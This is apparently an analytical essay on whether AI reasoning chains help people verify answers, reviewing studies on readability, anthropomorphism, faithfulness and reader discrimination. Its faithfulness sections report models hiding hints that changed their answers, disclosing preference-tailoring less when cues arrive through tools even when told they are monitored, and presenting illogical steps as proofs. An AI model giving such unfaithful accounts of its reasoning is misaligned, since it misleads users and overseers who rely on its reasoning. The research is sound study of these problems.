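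The explanation sounds as human as the raw trace. It begins "Alright, let me break down how I arrived at the answer" and continues in the first person. Yet people who read such explanations reported less than half as much effort as those who read raw traces, so chatty wording can't be the main reason raw traces were so tiring. Length and wandering are more likely causes, but the four kinds of chain differed in too many ways for the experiment to separate their effects.

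The easier text also wasn't always written more carefully. The summary for Collard adds that he joined another party "after his time in the European Parliament", a claim that does not appear in the raw trace. This doesn't affect the answer here, but it could mislead a reader who wanted to check the dates.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four models on each kind of chain. Three of the models answered most accurately when trained on raw traces, and the templates that people found easiest to follow were among the worst training material. Developers who want accurate models therefore have little reason to train them on text that people like to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that explanations for users should be produced separately from the reasoning chains. They tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only one kind of simple question.

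The main gap in the evidence for premise 2 is that participants never saw an answer without a chain or had to decide whether an answer was right. The ratings show that rewriting a chain can make it much easier to read, but not that reading it takes less effort than checking the answer directly. One list in the longer paper has ten one-sentence facts, which someone could probably scan faster than they could read 320 words about them.

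### What happened when people had problems to solve

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) included a group without a reasoning chain. The researchers analysed the results of 559 people who each answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People had to consult a chatbot beside the questions at least once per question, and could then ask it anything. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models got only five out of ten right, so accepting every answer was a poor strategy.

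One group saw only the chatbot's answer. Another saw a short summary of the reasoning, followed by the answer in the same message. The third saw the full raw trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers expected both kinds of chain to improve people's scores, and summaries to give people the most accurate idea of how well they had done.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
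|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Workload on NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Average session, in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of that number | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Neither kind of chain reduced people's workload. The small differences in the NASA-TLX scores were not significant. Changes in individual ratings may cancel out in the overall score, since frustration was about 9 points lower with a chain while most of the other ratings were higher. Fernandes and colleagues don't report separate tests of the individual ratings.

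Sessions were also longer with a chain, by 8 minutes for full traces and 16 for summaries. Not all of the extra time was spent reading, since people with a chain also had to answer three extra rating questions about every problem, and everyone had to wait while the chatbot wrote. But chains that made checking much easier should have saved some time, and there is no sign that these did.

People with summaries got about as many questions right as people who saw only answers. People with full traces got about 0.7 fewer right, a significant difference. That result is hard to interpret because the full-trace group used a different model. GPT-5's raw traces are not available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model whose traces are. Both models got five of the ten questions right, but their mistakes and explanations may have differed, and the smaller model may have given worse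 replies to follow-up questions.

Another difference is the button, which gave people in the full-trace group a chance to form their own view before they saw the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped them. If so, the harm from full traces may be larger than it looks. But the button also added a step, and we can't tell from the experiment what people would have done if the trace and answer had appeared together.

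The fairest comparison is between summaries and answers alone, since both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust without improving scores or lowering workload. This is evidence against premise 2 for summaries of this kind, but not for all reasoning chains. Logic questions are also an unusual test because all the information is on the page. A reasoning chain could spare a pharmacist a search through the patient's record, but these questions required no such search.

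Bhambri and colleagues found very large differences in workload, whereas a later experiment by Fernandes and colleagues found almost none. The difference between their tasks probably explains much of this. Bhambri's participants only had to read and rate reasoning chains. In the later experiment, most of the work may have been the logic puzzle itself, and NASA-TLX measures the workload of the whole task. Participants in that experiment could also skim a long trace or ignore it.

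Participants' comments suggest that many did little checking. In the full-trace group, 65 of 183 people described using the chatbot mainly to get answers, compared with 52 of 189 in the summary group. Only 38 people with full traces and 54 with summaries described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's. Another 19 complained that the full traces were a burden. One called them "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to shorten its reasoning.

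### Why easy reading can feel like understanding

All three groups thought they had done much better than they had. People who saw full traces overestimated their scores the most, because they got fewer questions right and didn't notice. Their average estimate was 7.91, almost the same as the 7.92 estimated by people who saw only answers.

People rated their confidence in each of their answers from 0 to 100. They were slightly more confident when they were right, by 6.5 points with answers only, 4.7 with full traces and 6.2 with summaries. The groups didn't differ significantly, so there is no sign that either kind of chain helped people recognise their mistakes. People who said they monitored and evaluated their thinking were no better at this, and they overestimated their scores across the whole experiment slightly more than others did.

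Fernandes and colleagues explain the overestimation by processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. People often treat this ease as evidence about something else. They may think a claim is more likely to be true because the sentence is easy to read, or think they have understood a problem because the explanation is easy to follow. A reasoning chain that is easy to follow could therefore make readers feel they solved the problem themselves. One participant wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of picking the right answer.

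The researchers looked for this effect in two questionnaires. People who saw either kind of chain trusted the AI more and found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use, a quality the researchers call hedonic appeal. When they analysed the two together, only appeal predicted how much people overestimated their scores. They infer that people took a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they had done well.

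This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers did not measure fluency directly, and someone can find a chatbot exciting because it is new, even if its text is hard to read. People also filled in the questionnaires after the test, so those who thought they had done well may have liked the chatbot more for that reason. Trust and appeal were so closely correlated that a statistical model has trouble separating them. Overestimation with summaries was not significantly greater than with answers alone, so there may have been no extra overestimation in that group for fluency to explain.

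If the account is right, it is a problem for premise 2 even when chains are easier to read, because a chain that makes the answer easier to check feels the same to readers as one that makes the answer seem already checked.

### Text that seems to come from a mind

Fernandes and colleagues suggest removing rhetorical flourishes and cues that imply human-like reasoning. Lack and colleagues begin their warning about deference with such cues. They say text such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection I changed my mind" encourages readers to anthropomorphize the model, or attribute human qualities to it.

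Lack and colleagues argue that anthropomorphism, or seeing a mind in an AI system, makes deference possible, but that readers defer only when they also think the system knows better. We know other people have minds, for example, but we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues attribute AI's perceived authority to computers' long-standing reputation for being precise and objective, and to chatbots' use of the language of an expert who understands the problem.

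The idea that an authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A pharmacist who deferred to the model in this way would drop their own impression of a small, frail man of 80 rather than compare it with the model's estimate of 73.

Lack and colleagues describe an older study in which clinicians saw AI advice with explanations that conflicted with known medical facts. Some clinicians decided that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also cite a dermatology experiment in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. That fits the idea that authority matters, since experienced doctors have less reason to think that a machine knows better. But they can also see more of the errors, which would produce the same result even if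 they were just as willing to defer to the AI.

The paper reports no original experiment, and its examples don't isolate human-like wording. It mentions that under 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to check it. The rest may be deferring to the AI, or they may have asked something too trivial to check.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) provides some direct evidence that displayed thinking changes how people see a chatbot. Participants talked with a chatbot about habits or feelings that troubled them. Some saw no thinking before its replies, while others saw thinking that emphasised either emotional support or expertise. What they saw affected how empathetic, understanding and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. This supports the first part of Lack and colleagues' argument, that such text shapes people's impression of the system. The study doesn't show that people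 handed over decisions they would otherwise have made themselves, and discussing feelings is very different from calculating a dose.

Lack and colleagues also warn that people who see a mind in a model may expect it to have general abilities. A person who can diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays usually knows a good deal of other medicine, but a model that does this well may be unable to recognise a rare disease on the same image. Similarly, if the pharmacist has watched a model reason fluently about ten ordinary doses, they may expect it to notice a weight in the wrong units, though its reasoning about those doses doesn't show that it will.

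### Should anyone call it thinking?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's raw trace "reasoning" or "thinking", and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". Their objection doesn't extend to explanations that the model writes afterwards.

Part of Kambhampati and colleagues' argument concerns words such as "hmm", "aha" and "wait". When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's traces as though it were a similar event. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no lasting inner state that the word could reflect. It produces text one token at a time, and writing "aha" changes only the text it works from. The model may have picked up the expression from human writing without the realisation that usually goes with it.

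They add that training usually rewards the final answer whether or not the steps before it are valid. A trace can therefore help a model get the right answer without being an argument that a person could follow. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a companion paper from the same group, argues that traces improve the model's performance but carry no meaning that end users can rely on.

On this view, making traces more human-like is a mistake because it encourages false confidence and may also make the model worse. Kambhampati and colleagues report that DeepSeek's extra training for readable English traces lowered accuracy, with no measured improvement in the validity of the traces. They recommend trusting an answer only after someone has verified the answer itself. For the pharmacist, this would mean recalculating the dose, which is the work the chain should save.

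Their argument about "aha" is persuasive. A reader shouldn't take the word as a report of a discovery, or "wait, let me double-check" as proof that a check took place. But Kambhampati and colleagues say their main question is whether the steps lead logically to the answer, not whether the traces are human-like. They also accept that some passages may make sense to people, but warn that nobody can count on this. Their objection to the wording therefore leaves open whether a reader could use the steps.

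### What familiar form can still do

A reader can find a mistake in a calculation without believing that a mind produced it. The pharmacist can compare the "132 kg" in the three numbered steps for the levofloxacin dose with the record, whoever or whatever wrote them. Familiar organisation makes this easy because each step contains one thing to test, even if the model reached its answer another way.

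This reply supports organising the reasoning, but gives little support to human-like wording. Developers can change one without the other. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives instructions for turning a model's reasoning into numbered steps, each with a single calculation, factual claim or deduction. The rewritten version must state any step the original skipped, without changing any value or the conclusion. If the original contained only "his kidney function is adequate", the new version would have to show the estimate behind that judgement, so the pharmacist would have a number to question.

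An experiment on layout offers some support. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), three structured, interactive formats helped people verify reasoning more accurately and faster than an ordinary written chain did. This result is more relevant to premise 2 than ratings of how readable a chain seems, because people had to check the reasoning. But an improvement over an ordinary chain may not be an improvement over no chain, and no layout can reveal a misread weight that the chain leaves out.

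## Whether the reasoning shown is evidence that the answer is right

Premise 3 is that the content of a reasoning chain is evidence about whether the answer is right. A chain may not provide this evidence even if it is readable or accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

### Four properties of a chain

A chain is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. It is valid if its steps support the answer, with each step correct given the facts of the case and the steps before it. It is diagnostic if it looks different when the answer is wrong.

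In the levofloxacin case, a reasoning chain could have one of these properties without another. Suppose the model took the patient's weight as 132 kg, calculated a clearance of 73 and chose the 24-hour schedule. A chain that lists those steps is faithful but not valid, because the patient doesn't weigh 132 kg. If the model instead copied the right schedule from a similar patient's record and then wrote out a correct calculation to go with it, the chain would be valid but not faithful. "His creatinine is only slightly raised, so his kidneys can handle the standard dose" will sound plausible to many people, but it isn't valid, because a small man of 80 can have weak kidneys at that creatinine level.

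Diagnosticity describes a model's chains as a group, and it depends on who reads them. It is also the property that premise 3 needs. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 doses right, and a pharmacist finds nothing wrong with the chains for 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. When a chain passes inspection, the chance that its answer is right is

0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 91.4 per cent.

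The pharmacist knew before reading any of the reasoning that the answer had a 90 per cent chance of being right. If only 20 per cent of the wrong answers had chains that passed, an answer whose chain passed would have a 97.7 per cent chance of being right, and reading the chains would be much more useful.

A reasoning chain can help readers judge whether an answer is right even if the reasoning is invalid or unreadable. For example, if a model rambled for pages only when it was about to give a wrong answer, the length of the text would be a good warning.

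### Testimony and argument

A reader can treat a reasoning chain as an account of how the model reached its answer. If the process sounds reliable, the answer is more likely to be right, but only if the chain is faithful to the process the model actually used. A reader can also treat the chain as an argument and check it like a proof. The argument then has to be valid, and the reader has to be able to test its steps, but it doesn't matter where the argument came from.

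In arithmetic, the reasoning shown can prove that the answer is right. If a model answers that 17 × 24 = 408 and adds that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, a reader can check every step and be sure of the answer. This is true even if the model memorised the result and made up the steps afterwards, because the steps still prove it.

Arguments also work well for factual claims with a source. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of an AI that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a biography that confirms it. The reader has to trust the biography and check that the sentence is in it. It doesn't matter whether the AI used the biography to find the answer.

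Reasoning about medical images is harder to check. A model might write that a cloudy patch at the base of the left lung suggests pneumonia. A radiologist can look at the patch and judge it, but a patient can't, and even the radiologist has to look at the rest of the image for anything the model left out. The explanation could still help as testimony about what the model relied on. Fok and Weld point out that a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung should raise concern. But the reader will learn about the mark only if the explanation is faithful.

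A reader can check the past sales figures and the arithmetic behind a forecast that a company's sales will rise by 10 per cent next year. But even a flawless argument supports only a probability, because the outcome also depends on events nobody can foresee. It would help to know whether the model worked from the sales record or just repeated the user's optimistic guess. Faithfulness therefore matters most for questions whose answers readers are least able to check.

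### The case for verification

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of some computer science problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a solution can require an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. A highlighted path through a maze is similarly easy to check.

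To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 results from 25 papers on people who made decisions with AI advice. They looked for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In 24 of the results, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. Most of these explanations showed which words or features had influenced the AI. In 21 of these results, people and AI did not achieve complementary performance. In the other three they did, but people achieved it just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In all five results where the explanation did let people verify the answer, including the maze experiments, people and AI achieved complementary performance.

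If the thesis is right, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. Such a justification is unfaithful, but others can still check it. By contrast, a list of all the weights in a large statistical model would be a faithful explanation that nobody could use.

The pattern in the 29 results looks clearer than the evidence justifies. After the results were published, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, so they may have been more likely to give that label to explanations that had worked. The tasks also differed. Trivia questions and mazes have answers that people can check, while many of the failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Only seven results involved written rationales, the explanations closest to reasoning chains. Four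 of these were successes, and two of those used interactive explanations.

Another objection is that an explanation can help without verifying anything, by exposing a bad process, like the mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but think it rarely works, because an AI can be wrong for a credible reason, and its explanation then doesn't alert the reader to the error. If the AI is right for a bad reason, the reader may reject a right answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

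They also concede that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can do. This matters because people usually seek advice on a series of decisions. A pharmacist who learns from a few faithful reasoning chains that a model confuses pounds with kilograms can watch for that mistake in hundreds of later orders.

A chain can also give less evidence for its answer than it appears to. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to choose which of three exits has the shortest route and draws only the route to its choice. They predict that this won't help the reader check the answer, because the reader still has to find the other two routes. Similarly, a chain that argues for one diagnosis without ruling out the alternatives leaves the reader to rule them out.

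### How often chains leave out what changed the answer

Researchers can't simply read off what produced a model's answer, so most tests of faithfulness plant an influence that the researchers control. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably made the difference, and a faithful chain should mention it. The usual measure is

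acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose chain mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with models older than today's reasoning models. They added features to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models often followed these features but gave other reasons for their answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information that the model should not have had. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains, which did not acknowledge the hint, were longer on average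 than faithful ones, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have been misled.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an opinion from the user, the average was 53.9 per cent. The DeepSeek figure can't be compared directly with R1's 39 per cent, because the two studies judged the chains differently. On Young's data, three automatic methods of judging gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

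Newer tests look at influences that reach a model in other ways. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences. In one case, the question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the evidence indicated the user's politics. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material from a tool, such as an email search, and was either stated outright or left for the model to infer. The researchers checked whether the chain mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

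All 15 models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, disclosed this less often when the same text came from a tool instead of a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This is a concern for the levofloxacin case, because a pharmacy system would probably fetch the patient's record through a tool. But Gema and colleagues studied opinions on contested questions, and their result may not apply to a misread weight.

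The 2026 results vary widely, whereas the two earlier figures were both low. Some recent models usually mention a simple hint, but they may disclose much less when an influence is indirect. Both studies covered only open-weight models. Outsiders can't simply repeat the tests on the leading closed models, because they can't see the raw traces.

#### Ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models of the time without planted hints, which are artificial. The models answered 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the reverse, where the right answer to one was yes and to the other no. The researchers sampled each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model kept giving the same answer to both questions and that answer matched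 a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions.

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and incorrectly answered no again. Each chain sounds reasonable alone, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the model used a different standard for the other question.

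The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude's figure is compatible with its 25 per cent acknowledgement rate in the hint test because the two have different denominators. The hint test counts only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, most of which the model handled without difficulty. They also warn that consistent answers don't prove that a chain is faithful. Inconsistent answers may not always be a sign of unfaithfulness either, since a change of wording could lead a model to recall different facts.

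The researchers also found that in difficult mathematics, models sometimes reached a correct answer through an illogical step and presented the result as proved. When they showed a model the same step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as illogical. These chains of reasoning are not valid arguments, and a reader would need to know enough mathematics to notice.

#### Omission and unfaithfulness

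The main objection to hint tests is that they treat omission as misreporting. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains counted as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those chains. One test replaced the whole chain with three dots; if the answer changed, the chain had mattered. For some models, more than half of the chains that had failed the hint test passed another test.

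Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual patterns. They conclude that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful. That seems right, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. A pharmacist sees one chain, not 16, and can't see a misreading the chain leaves out, whether researchers call the chain unfaithful or incomplete.

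Other experiments change the reasoning chain to see whether the answer changes with it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which correct steps were followed by a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed the wrong line in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, but one with 32 billion did so in only about 1 per cent. So in small models the visible steps may have little control over the answer. The difficulty of the problem probably matters too. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful to how the model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. On other problems, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

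### What a second model's summary adds

When a second model writes the summary, as at Anthropic, it works from the trace of a model whose answer it did not produce. The summary can show readers what influenced the answer only if the trace includes that influence and the summary keeps it. If traces included a misread weight 80 per cent of the time, and summaries kept it in half of those cases, readers would see it only 40 per cent of the time.

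In Young's results, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the raw traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers, so a user who sees only the answer can miss it. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. The models wrote these answers themselves, so the figures don't measure how much a second model's summary of the trace would include.

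A summary may also remove signs that the reasoning went wrong. A raw trace might contain two different weights, several attempts at the formula and a guess. If a model condensed this into four tidy sentences, the result could look much like the trace of a right answer. The summary would then be more plausible than the raw trace but less useful for judging whether the answer is right. Lack and colleagues warn that a partial or filtered explanation can make an output seem more trustworthy than it should.

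Summarising the reasoning interferes less with checking the argument itself. If a summary gives the weight, the formula and the result, the pharmacist can test them, whichever model wrote it. But a summariser could supply a good argument that the original model never made, and then the summary is no evidence of how the original model will handle the next order.

### Right answers with wrong traces

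A reader could judge an answer by checking its reasoning trace if valid traces accompanied right answers and invalid ones accompanied wrong answers. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested whether this holds in small models, using problems where a program can check every step.

*Beyond Semantics* tested models trained to find paths through mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search method, known as a trace. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the goal after writing an invalid one. In one experiment, 87.9 per cent of correct paths came with a valid trace when the problems were of familiar length, but only 51.8 per cent did on the longest problems. After further training that rewarded correct answers, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4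 per cent.

The group also trained models on traces from other mazes. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the ordinary models and sometimes much better.

Bhambri and colleagues found a similar separation between correct traces and correct answers in questions about short texts. On one set of simple questions, 71.5 per cent of cases had a right answer but an incorrect trace, and only 22.6 per cent had both right. However, the standard for traces was strict, and a program can count a trace as wrong even though a reader would find it useful. In one published example, the trace mislabels how two jobs overlapped in time but cites exactly the fact that answers the question. The researchers also report that only 28 per cent of all test problems had both a correct trace and a correct answer. This figure is not the chance that a correct trace leads to a right answer.

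*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study done with Kambhampati, modifies these conclusions. The researchers used invented school mathematics problems, such as finding how many organs a salt marsh contains from the number of manatees and the number of organs in each. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

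| Operations in the problem | Accuracy after training on valid traces | Accuracy after training on other problems' traces | Accuracy after training without traces | Right answers with an invalid trace (model trained on valid traces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 31.6% |

Always answering zero would have scored about 15 per cent, so traces from other problems were almost useless on the longer problems. This differs from the maze result and suggests that a trace's content can matter a great deal when a model faces something new. But the traces did not have to be valid. With roughly the first fifth of each training trace scrambled, accuracy on the hardest problems was 60.1 per cent, although none of the resulting traces passed the check.

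Other researchers also find useful content in chains. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports evidence that what a chain contains matters more than its length. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it wrote a chain, then copied that activity into a second run in which the model answered directly. The copied activity carried information that helped solve the problem, and it carried more when the original answer had been right. Readers see only the text, so they cannot check for this difference.

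Puduppully and colleagues say that their results can't be applied directly to leading models, which are far larger and learn from very different data, and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. They worry that reliability on familiar problems may not carry over to harder ones.

For a reader, though, an invalid trace beside a right answer mainly creates a risk of underreliance. Someone who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would have discarded 31.6 per cent of the right answers to the hardest problems. Overreliance depends on how often wrong answers come with traces that look valid, which the rates of invalid traces among right answers don't measure. In a mathematics problem with one solution, a derivation that is correct at every step can't end in a wrong answer, so checking every step would catch every wrong answer.

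Few readers check a trace completely, and some mistakes can't be found from the trace alone. Of the invalid traces that accompanied right answers to the hardest problems, 51.2 per cent had no errors in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, which the program could detect only by comparing the trace with the problem. The levofloxacin error is similar, since the pharmacist can find it only by opening the patient's record.

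## Whether readers tell right answers from wrong ones

Premise 4 is that readers use a reasoning chain to check the answer, and not as a reason to stop checking.

### Separating discrimination from acceptance

To test whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers need to measure both the share of right answers readers accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. Signal detection theory uses these shares to calculate separate measures of how well readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) and how inclined they are to accept answers in general (acceptance bias).

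The theory assumes that every answer leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The reader accepts every answer that makes a good enough impression. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, and acceptance bias depends on how good an impression the reader demands. The usual symbol for discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

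d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The average of the two z values measures acceptance bias, which is positive for people who tend to accept answers and negative for people who tend to reject them.

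Suppose the pharmacist accepts 84 per cent of right doses and 50 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1 and a bias of 0.5. After the hospital starts showing reasoning chains, those figures rise to 93 and 69 per cent. The pharmacist now trusts the model more, but d′ is still about 1 and only the bias has changed, from 0.5 to 1. If the chains had instead left acceptance of right doses at 84 per cent and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 31 per cent, d′ would have risen to 1.5, and the pharmacist might well have trusted the model less. So if a study finds only that people trusted a model more when they saw its reasoning, we can't tell whether the reasoning helped them.

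The number of correct decisions can also mislead, because the effect of extra acceptance depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the pharmacist goes from accepting 84 per cent of right doses and 50 per cent of wrong ones to accepting 93 and 69 per cent. If the model gets 90 of every 100 doses right, correct decisions rise from about 81 to 87, because the pharmacist rejects fewer right doses. If the model gets only half of them right, correct decisions fall from 67 to 62. Researchers often make the model wrong half the time to have enough errors to study, so extra acceptance does more harm in their experiments than it would with a better model.

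### Five ways of presenting the same answers

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct test of premise 4. They recruited 125 high school graduates online, in five groups of 25, and gave each person eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four from a larger pool. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's eight problems correctly. People judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

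One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace instead. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations by another DeepSeek model. One of these groups got one-sided explanations, which argued that the answer was right, and the other got two-sided explanations, which gave reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong. The paper reports the acceptance rates but not d′ or acceptance bias.

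| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ (own calculation) | Acceptance bias (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, which is probably too low because it treats each person's eight judgements as independent. The largest gap, between raw traces and answers alone, is 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be due to chance. The gaps between the four kinds of text are smaller.

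Palod and colleagues call raw traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates they report don't fit that description of raw traces. If traces had made people more willing to accept answers but no better at judging them, the trace group would have accepted about 68 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones. Instead, it accepted 75 per cent of right answers, and no more wrong ones than people who saw no reasoning. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw answers alone, a result that Palod and colleagues credit only to two-sided explanations.

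The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for answers alone, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for raw traces and 40.9 per cent for two-sided explanations. Yet Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that raw traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. They report no significance tests with these results. Most likely, raw traces made people both more likely to accept answers and somewhat better at judging them, in a sample too small to rank the formats.

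Even that would be a modest success, because people with raw traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It also fits poorly with the results from Fernandes and colleagues' logic questions, where neither summaries nor raw traces helped people recognise their own mistakes.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the answer correctly, with false trust in brackets.

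| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Raw trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

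People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, presumably because they could compare it with their own. With raw traces or two-sided explanations, they scored nearly 20 percentage points lower. Perhaps the extra text led some of them to abandon a correct view, but these percentages probably rest on very few judgements. The paper doesn't say how many, though 79.2 per cent would fit 19 out of 24.

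Two-sided explanations had the best results among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among those who could not solve it, raw traces did best on both measures, but these readers still judged the answer correctly only 59 per cent of the time with a raw trace, compared with 50 per cent for guessing at random. Palod and colleagues nevertheless recommend two-sided explanations for anyone who is unsure.

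#### Which explanations people called helpful

People also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations, which another model wrote afterwards, but for 56.5 per cent of the raw traces.

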